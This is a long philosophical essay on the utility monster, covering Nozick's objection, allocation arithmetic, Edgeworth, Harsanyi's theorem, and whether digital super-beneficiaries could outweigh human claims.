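# Arguments for accepting the utility monster's claims

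## What the utility monster claims and what it means to accept it

The utility monster is an imagined being that gains far more welfare from any sacrifice by others than they lose. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the family of moral theories on which the right act is the one that produces the most welfare. If only welfare counts, and the monster turns every resource into more welfare than anyone else can, utilitarians seem bound to give it everything. Many philosophers consider this implication a serious objection to utilitarianism, but some utilitarians accept it and argue that the common aversion to it is a mistake.

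### Nozick's case

The monster is part of a larger argument about rights. Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that rights are side constraints, which limit what anyone may do to a person even when crossing the limit would prevent more rights violations elsewhere. A patient can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later because the same person benefits. Nozick denied that a society can reason this way when it burdens one member for the good of the rest. There are only separate people, each with one life, and the person who bears the burden "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice".

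Nozick described the monster in two sentences in the middle of a discussion of animals. In *Constraints and Animals*, an excerpt from the same book, he was testing a position he called "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people". It forbids sacrificing a human being for the benefit of others, but allows sacrificing an animal whenever the total gain exceeds the animal's loss. He wrote that utilitarian theory is "embarrassed" by the possibility of beings who always gain enormously more than their victims lose, since it seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". He added that if people stand to animals as the monster stands to people, the mixed position would allow almost any sacrifice of animals, and he suggested that this makes animals too subordinate to us.

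Nozick wrote "unacceptably" in these sentences and expected his readers to agree, without arguing that feeding everyone to the monster would be unacceptable. His objection here therefore rests on an intuition, a judgement that strikes people as true without their having inferred it from anything else. His argument about separate persons could still hold even if this intuition were worthless.

It is also unclear which part of the case readers object to. The monster eats people, takes what belongs to them, and is one individual set against everyone. Chappell separates these objections in *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021). He points out that many other examples could be used to complain that utilitarianism demands too much or is too ready to violate rights. On his reading, the monster adds the apparent absurdity of letting a single individual's interests trump everyone else's. This distinction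 helps isolate the problem, but a utilitarian who answers only that objection has not yet answered the complaint about rights, which was the main concern of Nozick's book.

### Welfare, resources and totals

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists of (pleasure, satisfied preferences, or a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship), but on all these accounts it is distinct from resources, meaning the food, money and energy that people use to make their lives better. The monster is unusual in its marginal welfare, the welfare it gains from one more unit of a resource. It need not start out rich or even happy. Most people gain less from a fourth slice of cake than from the first. In the extreme version of the case, the monster gains more from its thousandth slice than anybody else would from a first.

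Totalism is the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if it contains a greater sum of welfare. Totalism only ranks outcomes, while total utilitarianism adds a duty always to bring about the best one available. Someone could therefore agree with the totalist that a world given over to the monster would be better, and still deny that anyone must, or even may, bring it about. Maximising average welfare instead of total welfare does not obviously help. Nozick observed that this rule would let a person kill everyone else if doing so made the killer ecstatic enough.

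Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, replace "utility monster", which they consider pejorative, with "super-beneficiary", meaning a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving welfare from resources. They are thinking of digital minds, which are conscious or otherwise morally significant minds running on computer hardware, and which they think people may one day be able to build. They use "super-patient" for a being whose interests count for more because it has a higher moral status. Nozick's monster doesn't need a higher status, because a unit of its welfare counts as much as a unit of anyone else's. Its claim to resources is stronger because it gets more welfare from them.

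*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary as an individual but then list rapid reproduction among the ways digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. This is a good objection, because a crowd that outweighs humanity by its numbers is different from a single being that outweighs humanity. Many people who would refuse to starve a city to benefit one utility monster would sacrifice ten lives to save ten million.

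### The four claims

Total utilitarianism could assign the monster several quite different things, and it helps to treat them as four separate claims.

The monster's mildest claim is to unowned resources. Suppose explorers find a mineral deposit on the seabed that belongs to nobody, and the monster would gain more from each tonne than any human would. It claims the whole deposit, and nobody loses anything they already had. The second claim is to resources that others hold, as when a government taxes people's savings and pays the proceeds to the monster. The third is to others' lives, as when the monster would gain more from eating the inhabitants of a village than they would gain from living out their days. The fourth is a claim to be created. If a laboratory could either build a monster or improve the lives of people already alive, and the monster would enjoy more welfare than those people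 would gain, the claim is that the laboratory should spend its budget on the monster.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the next. Someone who believes in strong property rights can let the monster have the seabed and still protect the savings. Shulman and Bostrom note that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they have the best results, often regard giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and redistributing other people's as impermissible. A supporter of redistributive taxation will let the monster have the savings too, but may still object to killing.

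That line is less sharp than it looks, because people need resources to survive and a large enough transfer will kill them. Chappell considers a monster that begins in terrible suffering and needs resources for relief. He finds it very plausible that the monster should get all the resources if they are unallocated. When people already hold the resources and will die without them, he grants that the utilitarian verdict is "much less obviously correct", but still considers it defensible.

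Creation does not fit neatly at the end of this sequence, because someone may think that we would owe the monster a great deal if it existed but have no reason to bring it into existence. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed up the underlying idea by saying that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom also describe an argument by Nicholas Agar that the dominant claims of such beings give humans a moral reason to oppose creating them. Someone may also welcome the monster's existence but refuse to be sacrificed to it. In an example of Nozick's, a couple have an extra child only because they intend to eat it some years later. Nozick insisted that the child has claims against its parents even though it would not otherwise have existed. What would justify creating a being does not settle how anyone may treat it, or what it may take from others, once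 it exists.

For a total utilitarian, none of these boundaries matters in itself. Ownership and the difference between ending a life and declining to start one matter only when respecting them raises total welfare. The utilitarian grants each claim whenever granting it produces more welfare than refusing. Someone who says they "accept the utility monster" could therefore mean anything from conceding it a mineral deposit to conceding it the human race. Partial acceptance means granting the monster some of the four claims, or most of the resources, but not everything total utilitarianism would give it.

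### Replies open to a utilitarian

If utility monsters are impossible, there may be nothing to accept. The philosopher Derek Parfit doubted that anyone can imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life, and Chappell agrees. But a defender who argues that utility monsters are impossible has to rule out every kind, including those that don't need superhuman bliss.

Briggs and Nolan (2015), in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, construct a utility monster from a cherry pie and a theory of personal identity. On that theory, if one person is going to divide into a hundred, then a hundred persons already share that body. Six diners are about to split a pie when one of them mentions an appointment for such a division next week. If the other five gave up their slices, they would lose 160 units of enjoyment between them. The extra pie would give each person in the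 sixth diner's body only 31 units, but there are a hundred of them, so the total is 3,100. None of them enjoys the pie more than people ordinarily do. One can avoid this conclusion by rejecting the theory of identity. This monster is also again a crowd, so the case does not show that a single being could outweigh everybody, though it does show that a limit on how good one life can be would not rule out every utility monster.

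A utilitarian can also reply that rival theories face similar problems. Shulman and Bostrom argue that most reasonable moral views are vulnerable to some degree, since super-beneficiaries could have stronger claims than humans to state aid or natural resources without anyone's rights being violated. If a government paid an equal basic income to humans and to a fast-multiplying population of digital minds, the payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. Chappell mentions a similar difficulty for prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Their view may require imposing great harms on everyone else to bring the slightest relief to someone wretched enough. These comparisons weaken the objection but don't remove it, because the problem is less severe for some rival theories. A theory that gives the monster unclaimed resources, such as the seabed,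 is easier to defend than one that lets it take a village from the people who live there.

The boldest response is to bite the bullet, which means accepting a theory's counterintuitive implication instead of giving up the theory. Shulman and Bostrom write that, from a simple utilitarian perspective and assuming everyone complies, the super-beneficiaries should get everything, and we should "let humanity perish" once human beings are no longer useful as a means to welfare. They are describing an implication of that perspective, and they themselves propose a compromise.

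Few people would accept the utility monster's claims without some explanation of why doing so seems so wrong. Debunking arguments aim to show that an intuition carries little weight because an unreliable process produced it. Korman, in *Debunking arguments* (2019), finds such arguments in disputes about colour, mathematics, religion and time as well as morality. All of them move from a premise about what does or does not explain a belief to a negative assessment of that belief. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets out the usual form. A causal premise identifies the process that explains why someone holds a belief, and an epistemic premise states that this process does not track the truth. It follows that the belief is unjustified, much as if the person had formed it by tossing a coin.

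Utilitarians who accept the monster's claims also need to debunk the contrary intuition, because an unexplained intuition remains evidence against their theory. Debunking, if it works, removes that evidence. But debunking arguments are, in Kahane's phrase, "purely negative", because undermining the belief that the monster should not get everything gives nobody a reason to believe that it should. The positive case has to come from the arguments for utilitarianism. If those arguments are strong, they also make it more likely that the intuition contains an error, and so more worthwhile to look for one.

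The debunking argument is circular if a utilitarian's only reason for calling the intuition unreliable is that it conflicts with utilitarianism. The argument needs evidence of unreliability that someone undecided about utilitarianism could accept.

### Three checks on a debunking argument

Chappell suggests a possible debunking argument against the intuition that we should reject the utility monster's claims. He says utilitarians may reasonably suspect that their critics have a status quo bias and side with humanity because humans happen to hold the resources at the start.

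First, the suspect process must be at work in this case, not just in others. As Kahane stresses, it must explain the belief without any role for something that tracks the truth. Status quo bias might well explain why people resist taking savings from their owners. But it cannot be the whole explanation if the same people also refuse to give the monster minerals on the seabed, which no one already holds. The debunker would then need a different process, or would have to settle for debunking part of the reaction.

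Second, the process that produced the intuition must mislead us in this case. True beliefs have causes too, and a tendency that distorts judgement in one setting may be sound in another. A defender of property rights will say that our reluctance to dispossess people is not a bias, since possession often carries a real moral claim. To show that the reluctance is an error, the utilitarian needs moral argument as well as psychology, because they have to show that prior holdings lack moral weight in this case. Calling it an error also assumes that there is a moral truth to get wrong. Kahane argues that evolutionary debunking arguments have force only against people who believe in moral facts independent of our attitudes. A critic who thinks that our deepest concerns are the source of value can accept the explanation of where the intuition came from and still hold it.

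Third, the process must not equally discredit the intuitions that support utilitarianism. Status quo bias does fairly well on this test, since it is hard to see how attachment to existing holdings could produce the belief that suffering is bad or that everyone's welfare counts equally. Broad appeals to evolution do much worse. Natural selection plausibly explains why we care about our own kind, but it explains at least as well why we think pain is bad and why we think we should help others at all. The utilitarian Peter Singer has replied that impartial concern for everyone is not adaptive, and so must come from reason. Kahane answers that if evolution gave us a partial altruism that tracks no moral truth, using reason to extend it to everyone only applies the same mistake more widely. He compares this to a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his own backyard. A visitor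 might object that the backyard isn't special and that the man should count all the grass in the world, but this consistency doesn't help if counting grass was pointless to begin with. A utilitarian who wants to debunk the monster intuition therefore needs a narrower fault than our evolutionary origins, one that undermines our judgement of the monster but not of ordinary suffering.

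## How to work out what total utilitarianism gives the monster

Nozick did no arithmetic and left readers to conclude that total utilitarianism would give the monster everything. Whether that is true depends on how quickly the monster's gains shrink as it gets more, and for many monsters it is false.

### The allocation rule

A planner has a fixed stock of grain and wants the largest possible sum of welfare. The planner hands out the grain one sack at a time, always to whoever would gain most from the next sack. As a recipient's pile grows, the gain from another sack usually falls, so eventually someone else would gain more. When the grain runs out, everyone who has any has the same marginal welfare, meaning they would all gain equally from a little more. Otherwise, the planner could raise the total by moving a little grain from someone who gains less from it to someone who gains more. People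 with no grain may have lower marginal welfare than the rest, because the planner can't take any grain from them.

The result doesn't depend on who owned the grain beforehand, unless confiscation itself does harm, such as causing fear or a smaller harvest next year.

The monster's overall level of welfare doesn't affect the best allocation either. If we subtract a large constant from its welfare, so that it is miserable however much it owns, the best allocation stays the same. The economist Ponthiere uses this point in *Are long-lived persons utility monsters?* (*Economics and Philosophy*, 2024) against Parfit's doubt that any life could be millions of times better than ours, but I think it answers only half of Parfit's worry.

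The monster's welfare must have an enormous range, though its level need not be high. If the monster takes nearly everything from billions of people, its gain from the whole transfer must exceed their combined losses.

### Two worked cases

Suppose each of n people gets √r units of welfare from r units of a resource, so that four units do them twice as much good as one. The monster gets k√r from the same amount. A person holding p units has a marginal welfare of 1/(2√p), and a monster holding m units has a marginal welfare of k/(2√m). Total welfare is greatest when these are equal, which happens when m = k²p. The monster ends up with k² times as much as each person, and its share of the stock is k²/(k² + n).

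A monster with k = 10 alongside ten people takes 100/110 of the stock, or 91%, and each person keeps a tenth of an equal share. A monster with k = 1,000 alongside 8 billion people takes about 0.0125%. It owns a million times as much as anybody else, but hardly anyone would notice the loss. It would need a k of about 89,000 to take half of the world's resources and about 890,000 to take 99%.

A single monster with k = 1,000 would take only a small share of the stock, but eight thousand of them would together take half. A planner who could build more monsters with few resources would also produce more utility by building a second than by continuing to feed the first, because a new monster gains more from each unit than one that already has many.

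Now suppose that the monster gains 10 units of welfare from every unit of the resource, however much it already has, while people still have the square-root curve. A person's marginal welfare falls to 10 when they hold 0.0025 units, so each person keeps that amount and the monster gets the rest. If the stock grows, the monster gets all of the growth. With 8 billion people and 8 billion units, the monster takes 99.75%. A monster with k = 10 on the square-root curve also gets 10 units of welfare from its first unit, but it would receive only about one part in 80 million of the same stock.

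People in the second case keep a small amount each, and if the stock were below 20 million units, the 8 billion people would keep all of it. *Is Equality Really about Diminishing Marginal Utility?*, a forum post that describes Nozick's monster as a creature without diminishing returns, is therefore not quite right to infer that utilitarians would have no reason to share anything with the other inhabitants of its world.

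The monster gets everything only if it gains at least as much from the last unit in the stock as anyone else would from their first. This can't happen on the square-root curve, because a person's marginal welfare rises without limit as their holding approaches zero. If people instead gained at most 5 per unit, the constant monster would get everything. The square root is a convenient assumption, and nobody has measured human welfare well enough to know which curve is right.

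Constant returns are more plausible for digital minds than for animals. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could buy faster hardware to fit more subjective years into each calendar year. They expect the gains to be close to linear at first, with costs rising as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

### When people need a minimum to survive

Both cases assume that people benefit from every bit of food. In reality, a person with too little food dies, so the first few sacks may do no good, while the sack that keeps the person alive does a great deal. The planner can therefore no longer decide where the food should go by considering one sack at a time.

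Tesfatsion (1985), in *Fair Division with Uncertain Needs and Tastes*, gives an example with one unit of a resource and two people who differ only in how much they need to survive. Each gets welfare of 1 − e^(−x) from any amount x above that need, and zero if they die. One of them needs nothing to survive. If the other needs more than 0.24 of the unit, total welfare is highest when the first person takes everything and the second dies, even though there is enough to keep both alive.

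If people need a minimum to live, total utilitarianism can also give everything to a monster that would otherwise get only a share. Suppose the ten people and the monster with k = 10 from the earlier example have 110 units to divide. Without a minimum, the monster gets 100 units and each person gets one. Now suppose each person needs two units to live, and their welfare is the square root of whatever they have beyond that. Total welfare is about 99.5 if the planner keeps all ten alive, about 104.9 if all ten die, and in between if only some are saved. The planner therefore gives the monster all 110 units, although an equal division would give each person ten, five times what they need to live.

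This result depends heavily on the assumption that death is no worse than having nothing to enjoy. If simply being alive were worth 0.7 units of welfare to each person, about what they would get from half a unit of grain, the best plan would keep all ten alive. Tesfatsion notes that if everyone prefers life to death infinitely strongly, the planner meets all survival needs first whenever the stock is large enough.

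Needing fewer resources can also strengthen a being's claim to them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year. Those minds would have a powerful claim to the energy even if they enjoyed their lives no more than we do.

People may also be worth feeding for what they produce. Suppose a worker in a world with the constant monster eats one unit and produces three. Feeding her leaves two extra units for the monster, worth 20 units of welfare, so the planner feeds her even if she enjoys none of it. If a machine can do her job for half a unit, the planner no longer has that reason to feed her, and her share falls back to 0.0025 units, which may not keep her alive.

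### When nobody knows who gains most

In the 1940s the economist Abba Lerner proved that not knowing people's capacities for welfare can be a reason to divide income equally. *Uncertainty, Equality, Fraternity* (Stewart 2021) sets out a general version of the theorem. If a planner has a fixed sum to distribute, nobody's marginal welfare rises with income, and each person is equally likely to have any of the possible capacities for welfare, then equal division maximises expected welfare.

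Suppose the planner has to divide the 110 units among eleven beings and knows that one of them is the monster, but not which. Equal division gives a total utility of about 63. Giving 100 units to one being at random produces 110 if that being is the monster but only 29 if it isn't, for an average of about 36.

Critics of Lerner objected that complete ignorance doesn't justify treating the possibilities as equally likely. The economist Amartya Sen later showed, without using probabilities, that equal division also gives the best worst case. Stewart tries several other rules for choosing under ignorance and finds that most permit equal division, although some also permit very unjust distributions. Survival needs are a bigger problem for equal division. If two people each need half of the only unit to survive, dividing it equally brings both exactly to the threshold and produces no welfare,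 so Tesfatsion's planner would do better to give everything to either one.

With a digital mind, the planner would usually know which being might be the monster and be unsure only how much it felt. That uncertainty protects people much less. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a machine feels nothing and a 1% chance that it has a k of 1,000. Its expected k is 10, so against ten people it still gets 91% of the resources, with a 99% chance that they are wasted. A sensible planner would give up a good deal to find out more first.

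### Edgeworth's acceptance

The economist Francis Ysidro Edgeworth accepted the principle behind the monster's claim to resources almost a century before Nozick described it. In *The Hedonical Calculus* (1879), reprinted in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), he defined a person with a greater capacity for happiness as one who gets both more pleasure from the same means and a greater increase in pleasure from the same increase in means.

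His planner first gives everybody just enough to reach zero happiness. The next portion goes to someone in the group with the highest capacity for pleasure, and the one after that to another member. Once the group's gains from each further portion have fallen far enough, the planner starts giving to the second group. People with equal capacity therefore receive equal amounts, but in general "the more capable of pleasure shall have more means and more pleasure".

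Edgeworth did not think this would leave the less capable with nothing. When he removed the guaranteed minimum, he doubted they would fall far below it, because no amount of refined pleasure could make up for extreme privation. In a famine, he argued, even unequals should receive equal shares. He accepted that utilitarians might sacrifice the happiness of some of the lower classes for that of the higher classes, but he set the limit above starvation, partly because starving people do no work.

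He was less careful about who had the greater capacity for happiness. He found a utilitarian basis for "the privilege of man above brute, of civilised above savage", and for privileges of birth, talent and the male sex. He proposed concentrating education on the most advanced, and suggested extra votes for people with more capacity for happiness. His calculations implied that people below a certain capacity should have no children, though he expected this rule to be less strict in practice.

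His evidence for these rankings was weak. He admitted that some of his applications rested on "supposed, rather than ascertained" differences, and he dismissed the objection that education produced those differences by appealing to what people then believed about heredity. Until someone could measure happiness, he wanted people to be very cautious about counting everyone equally. Lerner's theorem suggests the opposite, at least where the planner doesn't know who gains more.

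Historians disagree about where Edgeworth went wrong. Baccini (2025) argues in *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* that the hierarchy was part of the system from the start, and that its scientific appearance served to justify existing inequalities. He rejects the historian Peter Newman's view that Edgeworth began with harmless individual differences and later turned them into eugenics. A modern utilitarian can keep the allocation rule and reject Edgeworth's rankings, since the rule doesn't imply that men or aristocrats enjoy things more. But his example is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims that their own group has a superior capacity for welfare.

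Edgeworth also saw that a being with a greater capacity for happiness may be less efficient at turning resources into happiness. Baccini quotes his remark from 1877 that a hundred philosophers would be happier than a hundred capuchin monkeys, but that the food for a hundred monkeys might not feed twenty philosophers. If so, the philosophers have the better claim to the food only if each is more than five times as happy as a monkey. Edgeworth concluded that neither a small elite nor a vast proletariat should inherit the earth, and hoped for a "happy middle class".

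### Long-lived people

Ponthiere applies the allocation rule to a real difference between people, the length of their lives. He assumes that everyone gets the same welfare from the same resources in a given year, and that people spread their resources evenly over their lives. With the same total resources, someone who lives K times as long has less for each year, so an extra unit does them more good. Total welfare is highest when everyone has the same resources per year, so the long-lived person gets K times as much over a lifetime.

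One long-lived person makes little difference to a large society. Methuselah, who lived 969 years, would take only about a dozen times an ordinary person's share. A large group of long-lived people could take much more, and Ponthiere calls a group that captures almost everything a collective utility monster. If N people have ordinary lifespans and O people live K times as long, each ordinary person gets no more than a fraction S of an equal share when K is at least 1/S + (1/S − 1)N/O.

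In Australia, where the median age at death is 84 for women and 78 for men, Ponthiere estimates that the longer-lived half of the population lives about 40% longer than the other half. The shorter-lived half would then get 83% of an equal share. For that figure to fall to 10%, the longer-lived half would have to live 19 times as long as the other half.

Ponthiere leaves it to moral judgement when the remainder becomes unacceptably small, and few people would call 83% monstrous. He adds that Nozick would object to a transfer of any size, because it takes from some people on the grounds that others would gain more. Yet the same allocation looks quite fair when described as equal resources for every year of life. State pensions already work roughly this way, since people who live longer collect more.

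## Arguments that an impartial person should accept the claim

The allocation rule shows what the monster gets if we ought to maximise total welfare, but it doesn't give a reason to maximise it. The classical utilitarians offered little argument for doing so either. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham gave no argument for adding people's welfare together rather than combining it in some other way. The economist John Harsanyi tried to give one in the 1950s. If he succeeded, anyone who cares about everybody equally should want the monster to have whatever share maximises total welfare.

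### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, proposed that a moral judgement is the preference a rational person would have if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected. In later versions of the argument, this person also takes on the tastes of whoever they might be. Imagining life as the monster therefore means imagining the cake as the monster enjoys it, not as a human would.

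Suppose there are 1,000 beings, one of which is a monster. In the first world, all of them have a welfare of 10. In the second, the monster has 20,000 and the other 999 have zero. The observer has one chance in 1,000 of being the monster, so their expected welfare is 10 in the first world and 20 in the second. An observer who wants as much expected welfare as possible chooses the monster's world. Such an observer agrees with the total utilitarian whenever the number of beings stays the same, because dividing two totals by the same number can't change which is larger.

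This observer accepts a 99.9% chance of ending up with nothing, which rationality in Harsanyi's sense doesn't require. He relied on expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. In this theory, a chooser gives each outcome a number, its utility, and picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Utility can rise more slowly than welfare. If the observer's utility is the square root of welfare, the equal world scores about 3.16 and the monster's world about 0.14. The monster's world would then win only if the monster's welfare were above 10 million, compared with 10,000 for an observer who is neutral about risk. If the observer's utility has a ceiling, and raising welfare from zero to 10 takes them more than a thousandth of the way there, no monster could ever be happy enough. These observers are all equally impartial, so whether they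 accept the monster's claim depends on their attitude to risk.

The philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but he did not let them use probabilities. They choose the arrangement whose worst position is best, a rule called maximin, so they prefer the equal world. Rawls objected that using probabilities here means treating unknown possibilities as equally likely. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) call this objection spurious in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Harsanyi can answer that he gives the observer equal chances to represent impartiality, rather than inferring them from the observer's ignorance.

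Maximin also has implausible results. It ranks a world where all 1,000 beings have 10 above one where a single being has 9 and everyone else has 1,000. It doesn't eliminate utility monsters either. As long as Chappell's suffering monster is worse off than everyone else, maximin requires giving it any resource that brings it the slightest relief. Someone who finds the observer's gamble reckless would do better to adopt a milder form of caution, such as the square root, which makes the monster's claim harder to establish but doesn't rule it out.

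### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 Harsanyi published a second argument that doesn't need an observer. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk restate it in terms of what is good for each individual. It has three premises:

- For each individual, the ranking of prospects from worse to better, including gambles, obeys expected utility theory.
- The moral ranking of prospects obeys it too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally, and if it is also better for someone, it is morally better. This is the ex-ante Pareto principle.

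We can therefore give each individual a utility scale such that the morally better prospect always has the greater sum of utilities.

The proof is easiest to follow with one human and one monster. Each has a scale that runs from 0 for their worst possible outcome to 1 for their best. The moral scale runs from 0, when both get their worst, to 1, when both get their best. If the human gets something worth h on the human scale and the monster gets something worth m on its own, we want to find x, the moral value of that outcome.

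Let x be the value of the human having h and the monster having m, and count the outcome where both get their worst as zero. Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the human h and the monster m, while tails gives both their worst. In the second, heads gives the human h and the monster its worst, while tails gives the human the worst and the monster m. Each of them faces the same chances in both tosses, so by the Pareto principle the tosses are equally good. The first is worth half of x. The second is worth half the value of the human alone having h, plus half the value of the monster alone having m. So x equals the value of the human alone having h plus the value of the monster alone having m.

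The human scale is defined so that getting h for certain is exactly as good for the human as a gamble with probability h of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. The monster gets its worst either way, so by the Pareto principle the two options are equally good morally. The moral value of the human alone having h is therefore h × a, where a is the moral value of the human getting the best while the monster gets its worst. By the same reasoning, the moral value of the monster alone having m is m × b, where b is the moral value of the monster getting the best while the human gets the worst. So x = ah + bm. With more beings the sum has more terms, provided that we can combine their outcomes freely.

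Egalitarians, who think inequality is bad in itself, will object to the coin tosses. The first toss always leaves the human and the monster both well off or both badly off, while the second always leaves one of them far ahead. Egalitarians will therefore prefer the first, even though it is no better for either the human or the monster. Greaves counts this as a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle, but anyone who rejects the principle for this reason must sometimes choose a prospect that is slightly worse for everybody.

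### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't fix the weights a and b, and the monster's claim depends on them. If both are one half, raising the monster from its worst state to its best counts as much as doing the same for the human, so the monster's greater capacity for welfare makes no difference. If b is 0.999 and a is 0.001, raising the monster counts 999 times as much. Greaves calls this objection "well taken" and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

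Gustafsson and Kowalczyk close this gap with a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Suppose a human and a monster can both have a welfare of 0 or 10. An outcome with the human at 0 and the monster at 10 is then as good as the reverse, so rising from 0 to 10 must count equally for both. We can use gambles over the monster's welfare to extend the scale to levels that no human can reach. If a 1-in-2,000 chance of 20,000, and otherwise 0, is exactly as good for the monster as a certain 10, then raising the monster from 0 to 20,000 counts 2,000 times as much as raising a human from 0 to 10.

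These arguments assume that we can compare a human's welfare with a monster's. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng defends such comparisons between people in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, using Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that someone can perceive. If every such increase counts equally, we could in principle count the steps between a being's worst state and its best. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that, on this method, a more sensitive person gains more from the same improvement in their circumstances. A being might then qualify as a utility monster just by perceiving unusually small differences, which seems too weak a requirement. A wine taster who can tell forty grades of claret apart doesn't obviously enjoy the best one more than a drinker who can tell only four apart.

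Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that Harsanyi had shown how to add up utilities, but not that those utilities measure welfare. Suppose that everyone's utility is the square root of their welfare. All of Harsanyi's premises can still hold, but adding up utilities is then a form of prioritarianism. In the example with 1,000 beings, the equal world has a total utility of about 3,162 and the monster's world about 141.

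Harsanyi needs one more premise to get the utilitarian result. Under this premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Bernoulli's hypothesis, a prospect is better for someone if and only if it offers more expected welfare. A coin toss between a welfare of 21 and 0 would then be better for someone than a guaranteed 10. The philosopher John Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk suggest an indirect defence. On their account, the theorem and the principle of impartiality together force everyone to share one attitude to risk, and risk neutrality stands out as the symmetrical choice. But this is a weak reason to prefer neutrality to mild caution, which everyone could share too.

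Greaves offers a better defence, arguing that before decision theory, the word "welfare" did not settle how many times larger one gain is than another. In an analogy of hers that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk borrow, we can tell which of two boxes in a warehouse is bigger by seeing which fits through the door, but "twice the size" might mean twice the height, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. If welfare was indefinite in the same way, Harsanyi was free to measure it by gambles, and Sen and Weymark could not object that he had missed some other quantity, because there was none.

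Defining the welfare scale by gambles saves the theorem but makes it harder for a being to qualify as a monster. A being has a welfare of 20,000 only if a one-in-2,000 chance of its life, with nothing otherwise, is as good for it as the certainty of a life at 10. Very intense pleasure doesn't guarantee that the being meets this condition. Anyone who thinks no life could be good enough to justify such odds, even for the one who would live it, should doubt that the monster in the example is possible.

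### The separateness of persons

Rawls and Nozick both objected that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, and the observer illustrates their objection. Someone who gambles and loses has at least given up their own welfare for their own chance at a gain, but the 999 beings at zero never gambled and receive none of the monster's 20,000.

Utilitarians reply that adding up welfare doesn't assume a giant person who enjoys the total. Nobody experiences all the happiness of their life at once either, yet it makes sense to put up with a bad week for a good year. This corrects a caricature of utilitarianism, but the person who has the bad week also gets the good year, and the 999 aren't compensated in this way.

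Defenders of the claim also point out that if a gain to one person could never outweigh a loss to another, a government could not justify taxing the healthy to pay for a hospital. This is a strong reply to anyone who rejects every trade-off between people. A more moderate critic accepts some trade-offs and denies only that society should follow the same maximising rule that suits a single life. That critic can support the hospital tax and reject the monster's claim, but needs to explain how the two cases differ.

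Tännsjö (1998), in *Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, questions how far Rawls departs from utilitarianism. Rawls wanted social inequalities to benefit the worst off as much as possible. Utilitarians will often support the same policies, since a sum of money usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. The two theories disagree about people who are very badly off but gain little from extra resources, such as the severely ill, and Tännsjö notes that Rawls explicitly left them out of the worst-off group. He infers that Rawls too was reluctant to take the distinction between persons seriously when doing so would require large sacrifices from others. This doesn't support the blissful monster's claim, though it may be a fair comment on Rawls. The monster gains the most from resources and may also be the best off, in which case a utilitarian would accept its claim and a Rawlsian would reject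 it.

Harsanyi's theorem gives utilitarians a better reply because it starts from what is good for each individual separately and derives the sum from that, without merging people together. A critic who accepts the theorem's premises, along with impartiality and risk neutrality, has to agree that the monster's world is better. The critic can still hold, as Nozick does, that nobody may bring that world about, but Nozick's side constraints do little to keep the monster from getting resources that nobody owns.

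Some utilitarians argue directly against the constraints. In *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, imagines aliens who are going to suffer horrific torture. The torture becomes slightly milder each time they touch a human leg without its owner's knowledge or consent, and if they touch 100 million legs, they will feel no pain. Adelstein finds it absurd that the aliens should have to endure the torture out of respect for rights that protect nobody from harm. The example works against the view that rights can never be overridden. But touching a leg unnoticed doesn't harm its owner, while the monster's victims lose everything, and most people who believe in rights think they can be overridden more easily when the intrusion is trivial.

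### Replacing humans one at a time

Harsanyi's theorem applies to a fixed population, so it doesn't settle whether to create a monster, but an argument by the philosopher Frank Hong addresses that question. Suppose the resources that support one happy human could instead support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. Suppose also that 100 humans use all the resources in the universe, and that we replace them one at a time, each with ten super-beneficiaries. After 100 swaps, there are 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If every swap is an improvement, and if "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the world without humans is the best in the series.

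Totalists accept every swap. If each human has a welfare of 1 and is replaced by ten lives with a welfare of 100 each, a swap removes 1 from total welfare and adds 1,000. The argument is more troubling because most of totalism's rivals accept every swap too. On the view that average welfare matters, the swaps are improvements because the average rises from 1 to about 10 after the first swap and reaches 100 after the last. If a prioritarian adds up the square root of each life's welfare, every swap subtracts 1 from the sum and adds 100. Hong also considers a view on which welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. Each swap is still an improvement on that view, because it replaces one human life with ten that count as much as the best human life.

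Critical-level views subtract a fixed threshold from the welfare of each life before adding. With Hong's numbers, these views also favour every swap unless the threshold is 111 or more. But any threshold above 100 implies that even the super-beneficiaries' lives make the world worse, so it would be best if nobody existed. Maximin, if applied to populations of different sizes, also permits every swap, because the worst-off being has a welfare of 1 until the last human disappears, and 100 after that.

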